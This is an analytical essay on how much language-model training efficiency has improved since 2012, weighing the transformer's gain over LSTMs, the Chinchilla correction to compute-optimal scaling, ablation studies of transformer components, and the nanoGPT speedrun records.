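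Matching a 4.6% reduction in loss takes a lot of extra compute because loss falls so slowly in their formula. With their exponents, and with compute divided well between model size and data, loss falls roughly as C^(−0.025). The older design would therefore need about 0.954^(−1/0.025) ≈ 6.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Their full calculation gives 7.2x at 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x.

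Ho and colleagues' formula gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents, so its estimate of the gain is nearly constant, at 6.6x for 10²² FLOP and 7.2x for 10²⁵. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the gain would grow almost tenfold over the same range. Ho and colleagues' result is therefore an average over the models in their data, and isn't evidence that the gain stays the same at larger scales. The formula fits their corrected data slightly better when transformers have their own exponents.

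They compare the 7x gain with a total gain of about 20,000x and conclude that the transformer accounted for log(7)/log(20,000), or about 20%, of all algorithmic progress over nine years. This share also depends on the assumption that the transformer's gain was nearly constant. If the gain had reached 352x by 2023, the share would be 59%.

Ho and colleagues also warn that the result may depend on context length, the amount of text a model processes at once, which they didn't control for. Transformers may be better suited to long contexts, so tests with contexts of more than 1,000 tokens could show a larger gain.

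Gundlach and colleagues present their 77x as slightly above earlier estimates, including a 60x that they credit to Ho and colleagues. That attribution seems to be a mistake. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is the 7.2x, and they mention 61x only as Hernandez and Brown's result for translation.

### How reliable the large gain is

The two small-scale measurements, 7.9x and 29x, are fairly secure for these particular models. The extrapolated gain is much less certain, because a small error in an exponent produces a huge error in the estimate when extrapolated over many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's essay calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the way the gain depends on scale might itself change with scale.

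Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the modern transformer's by 25%. The gap is 0.026, so the change is only 0.0065. Their total for all the improvements they studied is normally 3,360x. When they changed the exponent but kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its fitted value, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed the exponent and left the coefficient alone, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million.

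The wider range exaggerates the uncertainty. Changing only the exponent rotates the line around a point at 1 FLOP, so it no longer passes through the measured losses. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, a change of 0.0065 in the exponent would shift the predicted remaining loss by more than 20%. The narrower range keeps the line close to the data but still covers a factor of 74.

The published confidence interval for the LSTM's exponent is only ±0.001, but even a change that small would move the 1,400x figure to about 1,000x or 1,900x, if the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed fixed. The interval reflects only how closely the points follow a straight line, and the LSTM's points span only about a tenfold range of compute, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. The assumed irreducible loss matters less, because refits with values between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the exponents relatively little.

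The paper's estimates have also changed between versions. The gains at small scales were 6.3x and 26x in the version that Epoch AI discusses, close to the latest 7.9x and 29x. The extrapolated total has changed much more. It was 6,930x, about twice the latest figure, in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML, a machine learning conference.

A bigger worry is that the LSTMs may not have been tuned as well as they could have been. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers well, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale. They accept that a more thorough search for training settings at every size could improve the LSTM's exponent. The modern transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in 2024, but there is no similar check for the LSTM. As a caution, Gundlach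 and colleagues note that researchers long considered SGD, an older optimiser, much worse than Adam for training transformers, until later work with better settings found only a very small difference.

Another reason for caution is that the slope Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs may not continue in larger models. Most of the parameters in their LSTMs are in the embedding table, which every model has and which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, this table takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer has 16 layers and about 16 million parameters outside its table. In a much larger LSTM, the recurrent layer would make up far more of the model, because it grows with the square of the width, while the table grows only in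 proportion to it.

They also trained on passages of 128 tokens and passed the LSTM's training signal back over only 32 tokens at a time. The 32-token limit makes it harder for the LSTM to learn longer connections, which probably exaggerates the transformer's advantage. The short passages have the opposite effect, since they leave the transformer little chance to benefit from long context. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

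Hernandez and Brown's translation results provide a rough outside check on the fitted curves. The transformer that matched Seq2Seq used about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at that scale the curves predict a gain of about 55x, close to the measured 61x. The transformer that matched GNMT used about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the curves predict about 150x, but the measured gain was 9x. Translation is a different task, so neither comparison deserves much weight. Still, the pattern makes sense if the curves describe the transformer's advantage over a plain LSTM and if recurrent systems had already closed much of that gap by 2016.

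Earlier studies disagree about how much a model's design affects its scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs in speech models. They also cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that exponents change little from one design to another.

### Recurrent networks that keep up with transformers

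Experiments with improved recurrent networks cover a much larger range of compute. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM. They analysed 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets of 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The smallest run used more compute than any in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment.

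The xLSTM models reached a lower loss than transformers at the same compute throughout this range. For models trained with 22 tokens per parameter, loss fell as C^(−0.050) for transformers and C^(−0.047) for xLSTM. These exponents are lower than Gundlach and colleagues' partly because Beck and colleagues didn't subtract an irreducible loss, so it makes more sense to compare the ratio of the two exponents within each study. Over the study's 30,000-fold range of compute, exponents of 0.050 and 0.047 would change the relative efficiency of the two designs by a factor of about two. The exponents for the 2017-style transformer and the plain LSTM would change it by a factor of about 30.

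The comparison may favour xLSTM somewhat. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops it, and they trained both designs with a recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model. They also used long passages, of 8,192 tokens, and their tests showed that xLSTM's advantage grew with passage length. A transformer can consult distant text more directly than a recurrent network, but this takes more compute per token as the passage gets longer.

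The result doesn't show that the plain LSTM would have kept up with the transformer. The version of xLSTM in the study can process all the tokens of a training passage in parallel, which a plain LSTM can't do. It also alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers as a transformer, and it benefited from years of research on training large models. Beck and colleagues suggest that xLSTM does well because its recurrent operation uses less compute than attention, which leaves more for the rest of the model.

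xLSTM shows that a language model can scale about as well as a transformer without attention. If the plain LSTM does scale much worse, recurrence alone can't be the reason. The cause might be the plain LSTM's smaller memory, its lack of feed-forward layers or its shallow design, and researchers could have changed these one at a time. The transformer's steeper improvement with scale may therefore have come from several changes that it happened to introduce together.

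## The corrected split between model size and training data

Developers who use the transformer still have to decide how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. In 2022 researchers found that the largest transformers at the time were far too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. Correcting this imbalance is the second main event in the few-events reading. Like the gain from the transformer, the gain from this correction grows with the size of the training run, but for a different reason.

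### Two rules for the same budget

Since training compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. With 10²¹ FLOP, a developer can train a 1-billion-parameter model on 167 billion tokens or a 10-billion-parameter model on 17 billion tokens. The smaller model has more error from its limited size, and the larger one has more error from limited data. With the scaling law constants given earlier, their losses are 2.34 and 2.42. The best split is between them, at 1.8 billion parameters and 91 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.33.

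In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated how best to split a growing compute budget, C, between model size and training data. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, and found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By these results, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

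They also noticed that their equations contradicted each other at very large scales. At about 10²⁴ FLOP, the loss they predicted from compute was lower than should be possible with so little training data. They concluded that their scaling laws must break down at or before that point, though their estimate of the point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different rule after training over 400 transformers of up to 16 billion parameters. They used three methods:

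- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The exponent was 0.49.
- They fitted the scaling law given earlier to all the results, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

All three imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should roughly triple. In practice this comes to about 20 training tokens per parameter.

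Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla had a lower perplexity on WikiText-103, 7.16 compared with 7.75 for Gopher. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

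The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser and a slightly different tokeniser, and its larger dataset was more likely to include the test texts. It is also the only such comparison at this scale. But the 400 smaller runs support the same conclusion, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) lists other groups that have since confirmed that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate. Some of that later work suggests that the best ratio of data to model size is lower when the text is higher quality.

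### What caused the error

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which developers normally reduce over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues planned their runs for about 130 billion tokens and used losses from partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than those of a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that most of the models in the earlier study were very small.

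Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected three choices by Kaplan and colleagues that had caused the discrepancy: their count of the compute in a model's last layer, the length of their training warmup, and optimiser settings that didn't suit every model size. Porian and colleagues also found that carefully reducing the learning rate was not essential.

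The last layer converts the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It holds a large share of a small model's parameters but a tiny share of a big one's, and Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their parameter counts in 2020. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, a model with 5.2 million parameters has only 0.33 million by the 2020 count, while one with 902 million has 826 million. The true size grows 174-fold between these two models, but the 2020 count grows about 2,500-fold. Model size therefore seemed to grow much faster with compute than it did.

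Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues normally used 3,000 warm-up steps for every model, which is about 1.6 billion tokens at their usual settings. A model with 10 million parameters needs only about 200 million tokens under the 20-to-1 rule, so its best run would end long before the warm-up did. This made small models appear to need more data than they do, so the best amount of data appeared to grow slowly with model size.

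In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) showed that the counting method and the small models explain nearly all of the error. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula was correct and used it to simulate 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested. When they left out the embedding parameters, the best model size grew with an exponent close to 0.73. The 2020 rule therefore described a narrow range of small models fairly well, with parameters counted in an unusual way, but it failed when developers extended it to models a hundred times larger.

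### How large the gain is

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from correcting the split without training any new models. They assume that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gives the true loss for any combination of parameters and data. They then suppose that a developer follows the 2020 rule, which in FLOP and tokens is:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Putting these into the loss formula gives the loss above the irreducible 1.69:

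L − 1.69 = 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.3/C^0.0756

A developer who always uses the best split needs this much compute to reach a loss of L:

C_best = 5.4 × 10¹⁹/(L − 1.69)^6.51

The gain is C/C_best, the compute used under the 2020 rule divided by the compute the best split needs to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, taken as typical for a notable model in 2023, the 2020 rule calls for 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The model's limited size adds 0.093 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.433, for a total of 0.526. The best split reaches the same loss with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain is 3.7x.

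| Budget (FLOP) | Split under the 2020 rule | Best split under the formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.64 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2x |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7x |
| 10²³ | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7.3x |

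Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler formula, gain = 6.13 × 10⁻¹² × C^0.508, which they recommend from roughly 10²³ FLOP. It is a poor approximation there, giving 3.0x where the full formula gives 7.3x. It ignores the error from limited model size, which still matters at that scale, and comes within 10% of the full formula only at around 10²⁹ FLOP.

The gain grows with compute even though the correction doesn't change the transformer's scaling exponent. With the best split, the loss above the irreducible part falls as C^(−0.154) at every scale, which is a straight line on the logarithmic graph. Under the 2020 rule, this loss is the sum of an error from limited model size, which falls as C^(−0.248), and an error from limited data, which falls only as C^(−0.076). As budgets grow, the data error makes up more of the total, so the curve flattens away from the straight line. The model chosen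 by the 2020 rule is about twice the best size at 10²⁰ FLOP and 15 times the best size at 10²³.

The two curves touch at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where both rules recommend the same split. Below that point, the formula implies that the 2020 rule makes models too small. The overlap helps explain why the error lasted two years. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and that finding it required very expensive experiments. The calculation supports his first point, since a developer with 10²⁰ FLOP would have wasted only about a fifth of that compute.

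### Why 3.7x is probably too high

The constants that Gundlach and colleagues use give an optimal ratio of 64 tokens per parameter at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, rather than the usual 20. The ratio also rises with compute because α and β differ. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the ratio stays at 20 only if α and β are both about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A.

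With equal exponents, the gain depends only on α and on r, the factor by which the model is too large:

gain = [(r^α + r^(−α))/2]^(2/α)

In that case, the best model at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP has 10 billion parameters, so the 2020 rule's 50 billion is 4.8 times too large. The gain is 2.3x instead of 3.7x at that budget, and 3.8x instead of 7.3x at 10²³ FLOP.

The estimated gain also depends on how the 2020 rule defines compute. Kaplan and colleagues used the least compute that could reach a given loss, which assumes that the model updates its parameters after very small batches of text. They suggested larger batches as a good compromise between training time and compute, and a run with those batches takes twice that minimum. Gundlach and colleagues put the whole budget into the rule. If we halve it first and keep their other constants, the recommended model is 40% smaller and the gain at 1.3 × 10²²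 FLOP is 2.2x.

Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.75x for models the size of GPT-2 and 4x for models the size of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. For each compute budget, they found the lowest loss predicted by the 2020 formula, then calculated how much compute would reach that loss under the 2022 formula. This is less reliable than using one formula throughout, because the two formulas were fitted to models trained on different text with different tokenisers. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depend on the tokeniser and have no fundamental meaning.

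### What developers had been doing

The correction only helps developers who were using the wrong split. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the way many developers chose their model sizes is unknown, and say their calculation isn't causal evidence. The sizes of the best-known models still show how far they were from the best split. The next table applies the same loss formula to each model's real parameters and tokens, and to the split that the 2020 rule would have given for the same compute.

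| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gain available from its real split | Gain available if it had followed the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.0x | 11x |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.9x | 13x |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 6.3x | 17x |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 3.6x | 26x |
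| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.2x | 14x |

Ho and colleagues read the low ratios of GPT-3 and PaLM as a sign that developers were close to following the 2020 rule. Both models were too large for their training data, as the rule would have made them, but neither was as far from the best split as the rule in Gundlach and colleagues' form. For GPT-3's budget, that form would have called for about 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is most efficient, because of hardware limits.

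The real gain for these models was therefore mostly between 3x and 6x, and their budgets were more than 20 times larger than 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. With the constants that give a ratio of 20 to 1, GPT-3's available gain falls to 1.7x and Gopher's to 2.1x. A gain of about 2x at 2023's typical budget seems more likely than 3.7x, but even 3.7x would be only about 16% of Gundlach and colleagues' total on a logarithmic scale.

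It is also debatable whether the 2022 correction counts as progress since 2012. Gundlach and colleagues compare everything with an LSTM that already has the best split, so in their calculation the correction restored an advantage that the transformer already had. If developers had used the right split from the start instead of the 2020 rule, the total gain would be the same, but the gain attributed to the transformer would be 1,309x instead of 352x.

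A developer who followed the 2020 rule as budgets grew would have lost a little more efficiency with each larger model, then recovered all of it with the first model trained under the corrected rule. The recovery could be very fast because the new rule required only a smaller model and more text, not new hardware or software.

### Training past the best split

Some developers deliberately train smaller models on more text than the 20-to-1 rule from 2022 recommends. The rule minimises the cost of training, but a developer also pays each time someone uses the model, and that cost rises with the number of parameters. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) credits Touvron and colleagues, who trained Meta's LLaMA models this way in 2023, with drawing attention to this second cost.

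Under the equal-exponent formula, a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter needs about 1.6 times as much training compute as one with the best split and the same loss, but it has 2.5 times fewer parameters. It therefore uses about 2.5 times less compute for each token it generates.

By the same formula, GPT-3 used 1.7 times as much training compute as it needed. A model with 200 tokens per parameter is almost as wasteful, so moving from GPT-3's ratio to that one saves almost no training compute. It does, however, allow a model with about 11 times fewer parameters to reach the same loss.

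Estimates based on published models can therefore miss much of the benefit of the 2022 correction when developers use it to make their models cheaper to run. They can also understate later progress in methods if the ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising, because each new model would be further from the split that minimises training compute.

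## The many small changes to the transformer since 2017

Today's transformers differ from the 2017 original in dozens of details. If progress is mostly incremental, these changes should compound into a large part of the total efficiency gain. In controlled experiments, the best-known changes together improve efficiency by 1.3x to 3.5x. But a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible has produced a gain of about 35x, almost entirely in steps of less than 1.5x.

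### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured the best-known changes by ablation, which means removing or reverting one component to see how much it contributed. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, and retrained the model. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version achieved. Each run used 20 tokens per parameter, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and they tried at least three learning rates for each version. They found these gains:

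- SwiGLU is a newer activation function, the step that lets a network compute more than weighted sums. It multiplies the signal by a learned gate, where the older GeLU applies a fixed curve. The gain is 1.17x.
- Rotary encoding tells the model about word order by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position. The 2017 transformer added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token instead. The gain is 1.44x.
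- Normalization rescales the numbers inside the model to keep them in a workable range. Doing this before each layer instead of after it gives a gain of 1.87x.
- The learning-rate schedule determines how the learning rate rises and falls during training. The three common schedules differ by less than 5%.
- AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, while SGD uses one learning rate for all of them. The gain is 1.67x.

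The last gain doesn't count as progress since 2017, because Vaswani and colleagues had already trained the original transformer with Adam, and Gundlach and colleagues found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW.

These measurements come from a very early stage of learning. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, and the model is so small that its embedding table probably holds about 3.2 million of its 3.6 million parameters. The passages were only 128 tokens long, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on length. Some changes also have benefits that a FLOP count doesn't measure. Better normalization, for example, makes training more stable, so fewer runs fail.

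### Why the gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also reverted the activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule all at once, which produced the 2017-style transformer that they compared with the LSTM. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55x more efficient than this version, but they measured only 1.33x.

They suggest that the parts of a modern transformer work well together, so replacing one with an older part creates a mismatch. Their analogy is a Model T engine in a modern car, which might perform worse than it did in the Model T. An ablation would then measure the damage from the mismatch as well as the benefit of the newer part, and multiplying the results of several ablations would count that damage repeatedly.

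Their comparison with the LSTM shows a similar shortfall. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change of architecture, predicts a gain of 21.7x, but the measured gain is 7.9x. In both comparisons, the prediction is about 2.7 times the measured gain. The LSTM result isn't independent evidence, because both calculations include the same four changes.

The 1.33x is probably too low. Moving the normalization gave 1.87x by itself, so a total of 1.33x would mean that the other three changes made a 2017-style transformer about 30% less efficient if the normalization wasn't moved too. That is possible, but the separate gains come from individual training runs, while the 1.33x comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues use individual runs for the combined changes too, they get 2.7x, and the gain over the LSTM becomes 5.9x. On a logarithmic scale, 2.7x is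 78% of the predicted gain, so the interaction is much weaker by this measure.

The combined gain may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as constant because the two transformers have similar scaling exponents. But even the small difference between the exponents would roughly double the gain as compute increased from the level of the ablation runs to a typical 2023 budget.

Despite these uncertainties, the four changes make up a small share of the historical total. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, which gives a total of 3,360x by 2023, their log share is only 3% to 4%. Replacing 1.33x with 2.7x raises it to 11%, and accepting the full 3.55x raises it to 14%. Their share is low mainly because the reconstruction attributes such a large extrapolated gain to the transformer.

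### Adding changes to a basic model

Sanderson and colleagues instead added changes to a basic transformer and found that the combined gain was close to the product of the individual gains. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters and counted the training steps each version needed to match the basic model's final loss.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
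|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Product of the three gains | 3.65x | 1.92x |
| All three together, as measured | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Rotary encoding is the only change made since 2017 that appears in both studies. Layer normalization dates from 2016, and the original transformer already had it. FlashAttention saves almost no FLOP, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

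The gains were smaller in the larger model, although Sanderson and colleagues classify these changes as independent of compute. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there were only two model sizes and the runs were about a twelfth of the usual length. The measure is also noisy. In the larger model, rotary encoding lowered the final loss by 0.144 and layer normalization lowered it by 0.044, yet layer normalization had the larger measured gain.

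### The case for 4x a year

The ablations cover only a few published methods. In January 2025, Amodei, who has seen how a leading laboratory trains its models, described much faster progress. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, he guessed that efficiency gains, which he calls compute multipliers, now amount to about 4x a year. One 2x improvement and four 1.2x improvements would be enough.

Amodei also mentions an earlier estimate of 1.68x a year, from a paper his team published in 2020. This is presumably Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, since a 44x gain over seven years is about 1.7x a year. He believes progress has sped up since then, and notes that the older estimate left out hardware and how efficiently developers use it. His 4x figure therefore may not measure better algorithms alone.

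Unpublished methods could explain part of the difference. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, used about a tenth of the compute of two families of openly documented models from 2023 but matches them on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The commenter found nothing in the Gopher paper that obviously explains the advantage. Byrnes replies that better training data could explain it, since Gopher's developers had far more text from books.

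The study by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023, so it leaves out later improvements. The same commenter lists more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that the ablations didn't test. One is Muon, an optimizer from 2024 that adjusts each update so that it changes a layer's weights by a similar amount in every direction. The commenter estimates its gain at about 2x. Another is multi-head latent attention, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in compressed form. This saves memory and so makes long texts practical, but the benefit is hard to express as a FLOP gain.

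Sanderson and colleagues' tests of a related method, multi-query attention, show how misleading a FLOP gain can be in such cases. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which compute attention separately, and this method makes them share one set of keys and values. In its original tests, it made a decoder generate text about 12 times faster. But in Sanderson and colleagues' tests, it reduced training efficiency to 0.67x in the smaller model and 0.93x in the larger one.

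Epoch AI's essay cites gpt-oss-20b, a recent open model, as evidence of rapid progress. The model does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions with about the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. The essay's best guess for all software progress, including better data and training after the pre-training phase, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. But it also gives a reason to doubt that most of this comes from new algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, even though they came out almost six years apart and 10x a year would imply a millionfold gain over that time.

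### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a 10x efficiency gain since 2018, apart from the transformer and the corrected split between model size and data. He allows 2x to 3x for mixture-of-experts models (which activate only part of the network for each token), less than 1.5x for the components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another 2x for everything they left out. Multiplied together, these come to at most about 9x, or roughly 30% a year.

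This is a guess, and he says he has no experience of training language models. He estimated 3x to 5x in an earlier version of his essay, and raised the figure after commenters pointed out methods he had missed.

Byrnes contrasts his 10x with Amodei's rate of 4x a year, which would compound to about 16,000x in seven years. Commenters object that Amodei gave 4x only as the current rate. Byrnes accepts this in part, but thinks a history with several 10x multipliers must still come to at least 3,000x.

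His main explanation for the gap is that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a laboratory runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers this to 40% until its engineers restore it to 60%. That fix makes training 1.5x more efficient. But anyone who measures compute growth by the number of chips has already assumed that the new chips would run at 60%, so multiplying that growth by another 1.5x would count the same gain twice.

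New chips can cause the same problem. If a chip can do arithmetic with less precise numbers, engineers may have to change the training method to use that feature. They may credit the resulting drop in cost to a better algorithm, but the chip's higher rated speed already accounts for it. Byrnes argues that the gains from such work are also limited, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its peak and a number can't have less than one bit.

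Published figures for chip utilization support him on this point. The commenter who listed the newer methods gives 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, and about 40% for Meta's Llama models in 2024 and 2025. Engineers worked hard to keep utilization at that level as clusters grew, but it didn't rise by anything close to the factor of thousands that many years of 4x annual gains would require. This doesn't rule out unpublished improvements to the algorithms.

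### The nanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun, a public contest, provides more direct evidence because its target has stayed fixed while contributors have improved the method. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They can't change the text, but they can change almost everything else. The starting point, a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes. The table shows the first 21 records.

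| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's reproduction | – |
| 2 | 6 Jun 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 1.43x |
| 3 | 4 Oct 2024 | 24.9 | Muon optimizer | 1.26x |
| 4 | 11 Oct 2024 | 22.3 | Improved Muon | 1.12x |
| 5 | 14 Oct 2024 | 15.2 | New activation function, normalized queries and keys, other changes | 1.47x |
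| 6 | 18 Oct 2024 | 13.1 | Muon's work divided among the chips | 1.16x |
| 7 | 18 Oct 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | 1.09x |
| 8 | 3 Nov 2024 | 10.8 | Separate input and output token tables | 1.11x |
| 9 | 6 Nov 2024 | 8.2 | Extra connections between layers, limits on outputs | 1.32x |
| 10 | 8 Nov 2024 | 7.8 | Less precise numbers | 1.05x |
| 11 | 10 Nov 2024 | 7.2 | More connections, doubled learning rate | 1.08x |
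| 12 | 19 Nov 2024 | 5.03 | Faster attention over longer passages | 1.43x |
| 13 | 24 Nov 2024 | 4.66 | Attention range that grows during training | 1.08x |
| 14 | 4 Dec 2024 | 4.41 | Extra token tables for the attention values | 1.06x |
| 15 | 8 Dec 2024 | 3.95 | Rearranged tables, faster code | 1.12x |
| 16 | 10 Dec 2024 | 3.80 | Split tables, attention in blocks | 1.04x |
| 17 | 17 Dec 2024 | 3.57 | Fewer tables, one attention layer removed | 1.06x |
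| 18 | 4 Jan 2025 | 3.40 | Tighter limit on outputs | 1.05x |
| 19 | 13 Jan 2025 | 3.14 | 8-bit numbers in the output layer | 1.08x |
| 20 | 16 Jan 2025 | 2.99 | Merged matrices, mixed attention ranges | 1.05x |
| 21 | 26 Jan 2025 | 2.93 | Smaller batches | 1.02x |

The total gain over these eight months was 15x, although no single record gained as much as 1.5x and the median gain was 1.09x. Just five records (2, 3, 5, 9 and 12) account for 59% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and most of those combine several changes. Muon contributed about 1.6x over three records, close to Jordan's own estimate that Muon reduces the data needed by 1.5x.

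Progress was also uneven over time. The record fell from 31.4 minutes to about five in the autumn of 2024, then stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), written by a contributor, lists 16 changes that then helped bring the time down to 2 minutes 20 seconds. None saved more than about four seconds. The contributor came up with most of them in their free time, after about six months of studying language models.

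METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds. By June the record was 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026), 35 times faster than the first run.

### Faster software or less computation

Most of the speedup comes from doing less computation. Hans Gundlach, the lead author of the ablation study, estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) that improvements other than FLOP reductions contributed only about 1.1x to the contest's speedup over the whole period. He relied on AI systems to estimate the FLOP for each record, but Jordan's figures for training data allow a rough check. By early 2025 the contestants needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a reduction of 13.7x, while the time had fallen by about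 15x, which leaves about 1.1x for everything else.

The 1.1x is a net figure, so software engineering may have contributed more than that. The new version of PyTorch alone gave 1.09x, and about a third of the seconds saved by the 16 changes in 2025 came from engineering. Some changes to the model probably made it harder to run efficiently, which would have offset part of these gains. Karpathy's starting code was also well optimized, so there was less to gain than in 2019.

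The rate of progress depends on the starting date. A 35x gain in just over two years is about 5.7x a year. But Karpathy had reproduced a 2019 model, and contestants quickly added methods that were already several years old, such as rotary encoding. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.61x a year in FLOP efficiency, which means the compute needed halves about every 17 months.

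At that rate, efficiency would have improved by 6.8x between 2019 and 2023, but his earlier experiments imply only 2.85x. He suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that some speedrun methods work only for this small model. The difference may also come from assuming a constant rate, because Muon and other important methods appeared after 2023.

The contest probably overstates the gain for larger models, because contestants tune every detail for one model size, one loss and one set of chips. Jordan agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to work at scale, and METR warns that the public record leaves out the ideas that failed. When Jordan scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a gain of 2.5x, while the gain at 124 million parameters by that date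 was between 3.4x and 3.8x. If the whole 35x gain shrank in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, it would be 11x to 14x for the larger model.

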